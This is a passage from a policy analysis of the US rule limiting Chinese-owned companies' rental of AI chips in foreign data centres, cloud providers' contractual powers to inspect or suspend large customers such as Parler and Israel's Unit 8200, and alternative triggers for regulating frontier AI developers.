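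"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in Commerce's 2024 proposal on cloud customers, so a supplier can't escape the rule by not asking. Officials also expect data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. After a year of newspaper reports about Tencent, a server maker that ships another thousand chips to Datasection could hardly claim it hadn't considered that Datasection might have a Chinese customer.

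Suppose a Japanese cloud company has 5,000 H100s in Tokyo and rents 700 of them to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is about 11 million TPP, so nobody needs a licence. ByteDance then asks for another 100, which would bring its total to 12.6 million. The cloud company now needs a licence even though the chips stay in Tokyo, because the rule treats this change of use as a new transfer of the chips. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The server maker that sold them in good faith has done nothing wrong, since what matters is what it knew at the time of the sale.

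The company can't avoid the limit by putting the extra 100 chips in Osaka if its two sites are "linked data centers". These are sites connected so closely that they run as a single system, dividing up jobs and keeping copies of the same data. Most large clouds work this way, so Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

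It is less clear whether the chips are counted together if the company rents 400 to ByteDance and 400 to Tencent. The introduction to the rule refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity". A careful operator would add all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster lists how the total is calculated among the main issues for companies to raise in their comments.

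The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, because officials don't think these pose the same threat to national security. The customer must use the chips exclusively for that purpose, and the exemption comes with reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A cluster that recommends TikTok videos wouldn't qualify if it were also used to train a chatbot. The operator would find this hard to detect, because the methods for recognising workloads from power and temperature readings were built to separate training from other work, and recommender systems also need training.

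Data centres that supplied more than the limit to such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

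At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s perform:

760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At that rate, the chips take about 384 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for the most capable models, and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. Renting them would cost about $17 million a year at $2.50 an hour per chip. A developer with the same chips and TPP would reach 10^25 in a little over six months by training at 8 bits.

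Newer chips use up more of the limit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two to four times the TPP of an H100, depending on the model, so a Chinese customer can rent only a few hundred of them. The table compares the limit with some reported deals and an older exemption. It counts every chip as an H100, which understates the size of the Blackwell deals.

| Chips | Million TPP, at the H100's rating | Multiple of the limit |
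|---|---|---|
| The limit itself: about 760 | 12 | 1 |
| Yearly exemption for small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule: about 1,700 | 26.9 | 2.2 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta: 2,300 | 36 | 3 |
| Tencent in Indonesia, through Nscale: 6,000 | 95 | 8 |
| Datasection's Blackwell chips, many of them for Tencent: 15,000 | 237 | 20 |

All of these deals are well above the limit, including that of INF Tech, which is not a frontier developer. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the small-order exemption in the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, an amount officials then thought posed no significant risk to national security. The exemption never applied to Chinese-owned buyers, but the comparison suggests that the new limit is strict.

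Chinese companies can legally buy far more computing power than they can rent. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so each company received 13 times the rental limit. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, printed in the Federal Register (2026), officials review exports of such chips to China case by case, but apply a presumption of refusal when a Chinese-owned company wants them anywhere else. Tencent may therefore get a licence for 10,000 H200s in Shenzhen more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia.

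That is odd if the worry is the amount of compute, but it makes more sense if the worry is Blackwell chips. These are too powerful to qualify for the January rule's lenient treatment, and Chinese companies mostly went abroad to find them. However, the rental limit doesn't distinguish Blackwells from H200s, and it counts a thousand H200s the same way as a smaller number of Blackwells.

### A limit on capacity

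The EU, California and New York count the operations used to train a model. Section 744.24 instead limits how much hardware a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A provider needs a licence to rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a single day, although the company can perform only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. A company that rents 750 H100s for three years stays under the limit and can perform nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

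The advantage of limiting capacity is that the supplier can calculate each customer's capacity from the contract, which lists the number of chips, their model and the customer's name before any work starts. The supplier doesn't need to know how busy the chips were or whether they used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are among the things that make a training total so hard to work out from a cloud bill. Nor does anyone have to decide whether generating examples for reinforcement learning is training. The rule deliberately counts inference exactly as it counts training, because officials want to restrict the running of advanced models too.

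A developer limited to 760 H100s can still train a capable model if it is willing to wait. The model on which DeepSeek built R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which these chips could perform in roughly four months. R1 was among the world's notable models in early 2025 but is some way behind now, and four months is a long time to spend on one run with no chips left for experiments. The limit would therefore hurt a company that competes at the frontier much more than one that follows a year or two behind.

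The other way to get around a capacity limit is to split the work. A Chinese developer that rents 760 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies has 7,600, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 38 days if it can train well across ten sites. It is legally unclear whether those sites would count as "linked", since the customer's software connects them but the operators haven't. In any case, each operator would see a customer just within the limit and would have no way of knowing about the other nine rentals.

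### Control through the chips

The chips in an Indonesian company's data centre in Jakarta are subject to American law, although the data centre itself ordinarily isn't. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States, but the United States claims authority over them because TSMC uses American technology to produce them. The November rule keeps that claim in force worldwide. It also removes a common exemption from the export rules for foreign-made goods if only a small share of their value is American. A server assembled in Taiwan or Mexico is covered if it contains a covered chip.

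The US government can therefore impose something close to a customer-identification duty on foreign cloud companies, which it has never managed to do with American ones. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the effect as a requirement that overseas data centres serving customers from these countries identify their end users. An operator that refuses won't necessarily be fined, but it may be unable to get more Nvidia chips, and cloud companies have to replace their chips every few years.

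The same design leaves out data centres in the United States. A supplier needs a licence to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country, and a cloud company that installs a chip in Virginia does none of these. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could apparently ask an American provider for the same number in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which is still in the Senate, could close that route.

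Officials judge the customer by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of what it trains, apart from the exemption for recommender systems. A provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Tokyo to a Chinese weather company for forecasting. Section 744.24 was never meant to regulate dangerous models in general. It doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, or to a French company that rents 100,000 H100s to train a model that is excellent at breaking into computers.

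An ownership test is easier to apply than a test of purpose, because a parent company's address changes less often than a workload does. It also avoids a weakness of Commerce's 2024 proposal, which would have required information about individual owners but not the parent company. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore clearly counts as Chinese under the new test.

The rule is harder to apply in some cases. A company founded in Shanghai that moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no parent may no longer be covered. It is unclear whether Inspur's one-third stake in the parent of Aivres makes Inspur an "ultimate parent". When the contract is with an intermediary such as NauNau Japan, the operator has to identify the company that actually uses the chips, because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access.

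A Chinese customer that stays under the limit can also take its finished model back to China. Section 744.24 restricts the use of the machines but not the finished model, and the new rule abolishes the Biden administration's separate control on exporting the weights of the largest models.

### Five countries and an exception for American companies

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Officials consider chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted to someone the United States hasn't approved. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

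Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that officials gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. Four of the choices are easy to understand. INF Tech and Tencent rent in Indonesia, Kratsios placed Moonshot's cluster in Thailand, and investigators have been looking into servers that a Singapore company called Megaspeed sent to Malaysia. Brazil doesn't feature in any of these cases. Japan and Australia, where Datasection has its chips for Tencent, aren't on the list, perhaps because both are close American allies.

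Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence under this part of the rule, provided the shipments are reported. Stan (2026) states in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. Amazon can therefore keep sending chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company that wants to build one there must first get a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers.

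The exception favours American clouds. It is open to small American companies as well as hyperscalers, but it is worth most to the few that already build on a large scale abroad. It also gives banks a reason to finance a landlord with Microsoft as its tenant rather than a local operator. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule does not limit how much of their computing power American companies can place in any one country outside a group of allies.

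Officials could defend the exception on the grounds that investigators can visit an American company's head office and prosecutors can charge its executives. But an American company may still break the rules. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and two other people with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). No court has convicted any of the three.

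The exception helps American cloud providers less with Chinese customers, because it doesn't extend to section 744.24. If Amazon wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance, it needs a licence like anyone else. Its advantage is in getting chips into the country, which lets it serve non-Chinese customers while local competitors wait for their chips.

### The government's case

Officials argue that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train and run models that help armed forces and intelligence agencies. The rule mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese-owned company already needed a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered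 Entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this. The argument is that if Tencent couldn't own 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, it made little sense to let it use 6,000 owned by someone else.

This is a good argument about consistency, because a training run produces the same weights on rented chips as on owned ones. The difference is that a provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, as Egan and Heim argued in opposing a complete ban. However, no provider seems to have cut off any of the customers described here, and none had a legal reason to.

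John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying China had exploited such loopholes "for years". Politics seems to have determined the rule's timing. It appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed.

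In its announcement, Commerce credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS now has to interpret and enforce a rule that others drafted, and that runs to 132 pages according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It had no public comments to draw on when the rule took effect.

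### Doubts about the past

Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the government's assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies "contestable".

The difficulty is that the bureau said in a 2009 opinion that cloud services aren't exports, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Japanese company that read those opinions in 2025, bought chips and rented them to Tencent had good reason to think it was acting legally. The threat of "future export restrictions" is also vague. An operator can't tell how long the restrictions would last, or whether they would cover spare parts for the chips it already has.

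Chips "destined for" a Chinese-owned company already needed a licence, so the government could argue that the chips in a data centre built to order for Tencent, with Tencent as its only customer, were destined for Tencent from the start. This argument is more convincing when the customer has a long lease on a whole building than when it rents a tenth of the chips in a shared cloud. Indosat's case would test the argument, because the company reportedly had its Chinese customer before it bought the servers. The old opinions still favour the operators, and a court might well side with them on anything that happened before 19 November.

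### What has happened since

Suppliers reacted before officials had enforced anything. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that Nvidia had told partners including Dell and Supermicro it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) adds that lenders have delayed extending the loans of a Malaysian data-centre company with many Chinese clients. If the report about Nvidia is right, operators with no Chinese customers have lost their deliveries too, at least for now.

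The region had been building data centres largely for China. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data-centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Wallstreetcn. Industry sources told Yicai that local demand can't absorb all of this computing power. Operators could look for customers elsewhere or install Chinese chips, which the rule doesn't cover but which still need time to mature.

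The rule is already affecting Chinese developers. Z.AI's next flagship model is behind schedule, and Moonshot has warned that losing overseas chips could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (roughly $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to domestic suppliers. These figures come from unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said publicly that the rule "sets everyone back in China."

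Moving to domestic chips will take time because Chinese factories can't meet demand, and another part of the November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. TSMC has suspended some of their orders. In the longer run, the rule may give Huawei and its competitors billions of dollars in orders that would have gone to Nvidia, as critics of a rental ban predicted. Whether that matters more than delaying China's best models by six months or a year depends on how much one expects to happen during the delay.

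China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures without naming any, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. President Trump left for Asia the day officials released the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back earlier restrictions to avoid upsetting relations with China. Because the rule depends on case-by-case licences, officials can quietly loosen it if relations improve, or tighten it if they don't.

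### Enforcing it

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance haven't decided how much spending to move because they don't know how aggressively the US will enforce the rule. In October a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200 chips despite being on a US blacklist, according to procurement records that Reuters reviewed. If officials can't reliably stop sales of physical chips to a blacklisted buyer, they will find it harder to discover who is using chips in a building in Johor through two intermediaries.

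Officials enforcing the rule have one advantage over those pursuing smugglers, because a rented cluster has to stay in place, with a power supply and a landlord, for as long as the customer uses it. Investigators can ask to see contracts, and a supplier can refuse the next order until the operator explains who the last one was for. The Commerce Department also plans to put pressure on governments by watching for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it may respond with import restrictions or tougher treatment under the export rules. Malaysia sells a lot of electronics to the United States, so that threat could matter more to it than any action the bureau takes against one data centre.

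The threat of losing future chip supplies matters least to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Suppose a company has 6,000 Blackwells and a three-year lease with a Chinese customer, and expects to leave the business when the lease ends. Officials could still pursue penalties for an unlicensed transfer, but they would have to enforce them against a foreign company that may have no American assets. Most operators hope to stay in business longer and will want to comply. Their contracts will have to require customers to disclose who owns them, forbid customers to pass the chips on, and let the operator cut them off if their answers turn out to be false.

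## How far can a contract control a large cloud customer?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can already suspend almost any ordinary customer under their contracts, sometimes without warning. Their acceptable-use policies, which list what customers may not do with the service, don't mention large training runs or require developers to test their models for danger. To stop a dangerous run, a provider would have to rely on general wording about harm or security, and a customer big enough to train a frontier model may have negotiated that wording away.

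### What the policies forbid

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has the shortest policy. AWS (2021) bans illegal activity, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computers, and spam. Google bans much the same things. Microsoft's *For Online Services* also restricts uses in which a failure of the service could kill or injure someone. That restriction would cover a hospital system that could go down, but it does not clearly cover a model that works as intended and helps someone make a weapon.

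A developer could therefore train a model that excels at breaking into computers, probably without violating any of the three policies, as long as nobody used the rented machines for an actual break-in.

Amazon's safety rules for AI cover the AI services it provides. In its responsible AI policy, AWS (2025) requires customers who use those services for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis or lending, to assess the risks and put human oversight in place. They must also explain their intended uses on request. A developer that rents 100,000 chips without using those services apparently has no explicit safety duties. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers that scan the inputs and outputs of models Amazon hosts. Amazon does not have this view of models that customers train with their own software.

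Microsoft's general terms bar customers from using the output of its generative AI services to train models that do much the same job as Microsoft's own. The clause protects Microsoft from competitors and does not address public safety.

The existing terms closest to a rule about training runs are those on cryptocurrency mining. AWS (2026) bans mining in its service terms, while Google and Microsoft require customers to get written approval first. Mining is legal in most countries, so these clauses show that a provider can forbid a kind of computation simply because it doesn't want it. A one-sentence clause could require written approval for any training run above 10^25 operations. Providers have little reason to add one, since no law requires it and their best customers would object.

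### Powers to inspect and suspend

Under their standard terms, the three companies differ a good deal in what they can check and how fast they can act. The Google column uses its October 2025 terms, which Google has since amended.

| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on a customer | Can demand information, but looks at content only to run the service or obey the law | Can review a customer's data and applications when it investigates a possible breach | No inspection right in the acceptable-use policy |
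| Suspending service | Immediately, for a security risk, possible liability or a serious breach | After 24 hours to fix a policy breach, or immediately in urgent cases | After reasonable notice, or immediately if it thinks it must |
| When new wording takes effect | When AWS posts it | Usually 30 days after posting | When the customer renews |

The standard AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) lets the company suspend a customer if it "reasonably" determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party. A training run would presumably qualify if credible evidence showed it was dangerous. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A request need not be a court order, so an official with a good reason could ask Amazon to close an account without needing a new law.

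An official could also ask a provider to stop serving a customer for a bad reason. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks shortly after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff asked about the hosting. Amazon said it acted because WikiLeaks had broken its terms.

AWS has less power to inspect a customer's activity than to suspend the customer's service. It promises not to access a customer's content except to provide the service or comply with the law, though it can ask for whatever information it reasonably needs to verify compliance. The labels that customers attach to their machines don't count as content, so AWS could see that 5,000 machines were tagged "pretraining", which would suggest a large training run. Google's terms (2025) go further and let it examine the customer's data, at least where the customer hasn't encrypted it.

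Some existing clauses could help against a customer that hides a large training run. Google forbids customers to create several accounts that act as one to get around usage limits, and AWS has a similar ban. Customers who ask AWS for higher limits must also give accurate information. If AWS asked what 20,000 extra chips were for and the customer lied, the lie would be a breach of contract even if the training run wasn't. But these clauses apply only to each company's own cloud, so a developer that rents half its chips from AWS and half from Google doesn't breach them.

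Google seems to be widening its powers. According to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, an update in September expanded the grounds for suspension and added charges for what Google calls "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and attempts to avoid fees or limits.

### Resellers and their customers

A reseller's customer may have no contract with the company that runs the machines. The three providers handle this differently, and the gap is smaller than it first appears.

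Google normally requires a reseller's customers to accept Google's own terms directly. Google's *Exemptions to requirement for resold customers to enter into direct terms* lists the exceptions, including public bodies worldwide, some customers with special data controls, and anyone Google agrees in writing to exempt. Google can also exempt a reseller in writing, so one agreement can release all of that reseller's customers. In July 2026 Google added a clarification about handling abuse by customers without direct terms, which suggests that such abuse occurs.

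AWS relies more on the reseller. In its terms for US federal agencies, AWS (2020) leaves the main contract to the reseller but makes access conditional on following Amazon's policies. A clause in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* lets AWS immediately suspend the reseller accounts a customer uses. AWS then notifies the reseller, which must tell the customer.

Ordinary customers of AWS and Microsoft may not resell the service. Microsoft lets them build managed services for others on its cloud, but holds them responsible for what those users do. AWS goes a little further and treats anything a customer allows or helps its users to do as the customer's own act.

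A provider can usually cut off a reseller's customer by suspending the account, but it may have no right to ask that customer questions. A customer renting through two intermediaries, as Datasection's big customer reportedly does in Japan, has a contract only with the nearest one. The provider would need each intermediary to have written a duty to answer questions into the next contract, and to be willing to enforce it.

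### Customers too big to cut off

Standard terms are for customers who accept them with a click. Google's published terms don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate "offline" version, and big customers routinely get one. The US government's changes to Google's terms are public, and a version for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft preserves the Justice Department's right to defend the government in court.

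A frontier developer can ask for much more than that. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. That is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in the year to May 2025. OpenAI also committed $250 billion to Microsoft and $38 billion to Amazon that autumn. By then its contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion, more than four times CoreWeave's 2025 revenue.

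Even Microsoft, one of the largest and most diversified companies, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of its $625 billion in signed but undelivered commercial business. Anthropic's commitments make smaller suppliers similarly dependent on it, Nscale most of all.

If Oracle suspended OpenAI for 30 days over a worrying training run, about $5 billion of business would be at stake. Oracle might still get paid, because under terms like Amazon's, customers owe the fees they run up during a suspension. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus describes most of its business as "take-or-pay", meaning customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. But the customer would surely argue that the supplier had no right to suspend it and had therefore breached the contract.

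AWS's standard agreement limits how much such a dispute can cost. Neither side can claim lost profits, and damages can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That cap is low for a small web company, but it would be $60 billion for a customer that pays that much a year.

AI-only clouds are even more exposed to losing a large customer. CoreWeave's prospectus shows that 62% of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. SpaceX is an exception because it can eventually end its Anthropic contracts on 90 days' notice.

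### Parler, gone in a weekend

Amazon's suspension of Parler shows how fast a cloud provider can use its contract to cut off a customer. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran on AWS. Its contract banned content that encouraged violence and let Amazon suspend the account immediately. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day.

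The posts were public, so Amazon did not need to inspect a server to discover the breach. In a letter that BuzzFeed News published, Amazon said that over several weeks it had flagged 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective process for removing them.

Parler sued, pointing to a clause that gave customers 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Another clause let Amazon act at once, and Parler hadn't denied that it was breaking the rules. Parler was back online on 15 February, five weeks after it went down, hosted by a much smaller company, SkySilk.

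Amazon has since given up some of this power. Under the current agreement, it can immediately terminate a customer for a breach only if the problem can't be fixed or remains unfixed 30 days after a suspension. It can still suspend service immediately, which is what would matter for a training run.

A frontier developer would be harder for a cloud provider to suspend than Parler was, because its training runs aren't public, it pays far more, and the provider may own shares in it. But a suspension would hurt the developer more, because advanced chips are scarce, while many companies sell the ordinary web servers Parler needed.

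### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands.

Microsoft said its terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The acceptable-use policy doesn't mention surveillance, but it bans illegal use and violating "the rights of others", and Microsoft evidently read one of these bans broadly enough to cover the calls. This suggests that a provider might also be able to use general wording against a dangerous training run.

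It is less encouraging that Microsoft needed journalists with inside sources to show what records it already had meant. In May 2025, after earlier press reports and staff protests, it announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The August report prompted a second review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said this one relied on the company's business records and didn't look at the customer's content. Those records, which included the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, supported parts of the Guardian's account.

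On 25 September Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions belonging to the unit but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity services. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to put the data on AWS.

Fifty days passed between the article and the suspension. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Moving the data would also have been cheap, since transferring 8,000 terabytes costs about $720,000 at list price, and a frontier model's weights are far smaller. A developer could therefore finish training a model and move it elsewhere before a seven-week review ended in suspension.

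Microsoft could also afford to act, because losing one intelligence unit's payments can hardly matter to a company with revenue of $282 billion a year, though losing OpenAI's would.

### A contract that forbids cutting off the customer

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three publications reported, based on leaked Israeli finance-ministry documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if they conclude that the government has broken their terms of service. The companies would reportedly face financial penalties and a lawsuit if they cut off or limited access.

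The documents also describe a secret signal. If a court in another country made one of the companies hand over Israeli data and forbade it to say so, the company would pay Israel a sum based on that country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39).

Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and Google has said elsewhere that its policies apply to Nimbus customers. Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law. No court has examined the reported terms, but they are consistent with internal Google documents that The Intercept described in May 2025. According to those documents, Google's own advisers warned before it signed that the company would have little insight into how Israel used the service and little power to restrict it.

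No provider has suspended any service under Nimbus, and the customer has had no reason to leave. According to the Guardian, Microsoft also bid for the contract, and its refusal to accept some of Israel's demands hurt its chances. Microsoft lost the contract but kept its right to cut off a customer. When it later used that right against Unit 8200, the unit reportedly looked to Amazon, one of the companies that had given up that right.

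A government has special reasons to demand such terms, because it can't let a foreign company shut down essential services such as tax collection. A developer that commits $110 billion to one supplier also has reasons to demand them, including investors who want assurance that it will keep its access to the chips. If Google and Amazon accepted this clause for about $1.2 billion, they might find it hard to refuse a weaker version for roughly a hundred times as much.

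### Who can enforce the agreement?

Even a well-written ban depends on someone choosing to enforce it. AWS says it "may" investigate violations, so it breaks no promise if it ignores them. Its customer agreement also gives no rights to outsiders. If a developer breached the policy by training a dangerous model on Amazon's chips, anyone the model injured couldn't sue under the contract, although other kinds of lawsuit might be possible. A state attorney general couldn't enforce the contract either.

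Disputes between AWS and its American customers mostly go to arbitration instead of open court, so outsiders might never learn that Amazon had suspended a frontier developer, or why. The Parler case became public partly because Parler wanted it to.

The AWS contract also makes customers "solely responsible" for export compliance in how they use the service. They must promise that neither they nor their owners are on a sanctions or restricted-party list. Many large Chinese companies aren't on any such list, so Amazon couldn't tell from this promise whether a customer in Malaysia counts as Chinese under the November export rule.

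### What contracts do well

Contracts are still the fastest tool available. AWS can change its policies by posting a new version, and Google's changes usually take effect in 30 days, while the US Commerce Department took three years to propose its customer-identification rule. Within a week, AWS could require customers on its standard terms to report every large training run. Customers with negotiated contracts would have to agree to an amendment, which is a serious limitation because nearly all frontier developers have such contracts.

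A provider can also enforce a contract across borders without a treaty. Microsoft, an American company, disabled services to an Israeli customer with data in the Netherlands, and no government had to agree. An American provider that runs a data centre in Norway can stop a training run there, which a California statute can't easily do.

Contracts can also extend legal duties to companies that a law doesn't cover. Google already requires customers who mainly host other people's content to publish rules, accept complaints and act on them. A provider could similarly require every large developer to publish and follow a safety framework like the one California demands. A developer in Singapore with no business in California would then have a reason to follow California's approach, because it could lose access to the provider's chips if it broke its framework.

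Contract terms can be a strong form of control when a government writes them, as in European privacy law. AWS's service terms include the European Commission's standard contractual clauses for sending personal data abroad. Companies can't weaken these clauses, and the people whose data is at stake can enforce many of them directly. Lawmakers can therefore make exceptions to the usual rule that outsiders can't enforce a contract. They could write a standard clause on large training runs, require cloud providers to use it, and give a regulator the right to enforce it against either the provider or the customer.

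### What a statute would have to add

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which must by law check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Unlike an airline, a cloud provider that relies on contract alone must decide for itself what makes a customer dangerous, and its rivals don't have to follow the same rules.

The most useful addition would be a right to inspect that no customer could negotiate away. The EU already has a similar rule in banking. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank's contract for critical cloud services to let both the bank and its regulator inspect and audit the provider. In November 2025, European supervisors also placed 19 critical technology suppliers under direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For AI training, the provider or regulator would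 instead inspect the customer. A regulator could review the developer's compute records and safety tests without revealing them to the provider, which may be a competitor.

Providers that refuse service would also need protection from lawsuits. A supplier facing a possible claim of $60 billion will wait until it is certain, and by then the run may have finished. Full protection makes sense for a provider that obeys an official order, but it would be risky for one that acts on its own judgment, because Google could then shut down a competitor's training run and call it a safety decision. One compromise would protect a suspension of perhaps 72 hours, after which the provider would have to restore the service unless a regulator had confirmed the decision. A developer restarting from its last saved copy would face a tolerable delay of about three days.

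The same law would have to override clauses like those reported in Israel's Nimbus contract. A contract can't lawfully require a company to disobey a valid order, but a company that risked an Israeli lawsuit by obeying an American order might hesitate, and foreign courts might not side with the United States. The order would at least need to be clear and public enough for the provider to cite.

Penalties would have to fall on the provider as well as the developer. Under a standard contract, a dishonest customer can at worst lose the service and perhaps owe some money, and a provider that knowingly ignores the dishonesty faces no penalty.

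Innocent users need protection too. When Amazon suspended Parler, every user lost the service, including those who had posted nothing objectionable. If Amazon suspended Anthropic entirely, businesses that rely on Claude would lose access to it because of a training run they knew nothing about. Microsoft handled Unit 8200 better in this respect, because it disabled particular subscriptions and left the rest running.

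A statute could make it easier to stop training without interrupting service by requiring frontier developers to train and serve their models from separate accounts. An official could then order a provider to freeze only the training account. The order should also require the provider to keep the partly trained weights. Microsoft's standard agreement lets it delete a customer's data if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days of a suspension, and deletion would destroy the best evidence of what the developer was building. Separate accounts would also give the provider something specific to check, since heavy training on an account registered for serving customers would itself be a breach.

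## Would a different trigger or check work better?

A law needs a trigger, meaning a fact that puts a company under a duty, and a way to check that fact. Training compute is a poor trigger when a developer can train a strong model with little compute, and cloud providers' records don't reliably show how much compute a developer used if it owns some of its chips. Researchers and AI companies have proposed replacements for both, but most fix only one of the two problems.

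### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes attaching legal duties to companies instead of models. The duties would apply to a company that spent enough on AI research and development in a year. They would cover how it runs its whole business, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models.

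A spending test avoids several problems with counting operations. A developer can split a run among three clouds or distil a large model into a small one, but the cost still appears in its accounts. The test also works when progress comes from methods other than pre-training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their rules on ever larger pre-training runs just as companies turned to other methods.

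The company reports the figure, and financial auditors and tax authorities can check it without seeing a model. They would still have to decide what counts as AI research. Google, for example, uses the same kinds of chips for search, advertising and training Gemini, and it has some freedom in how it divides their cost among these uses.

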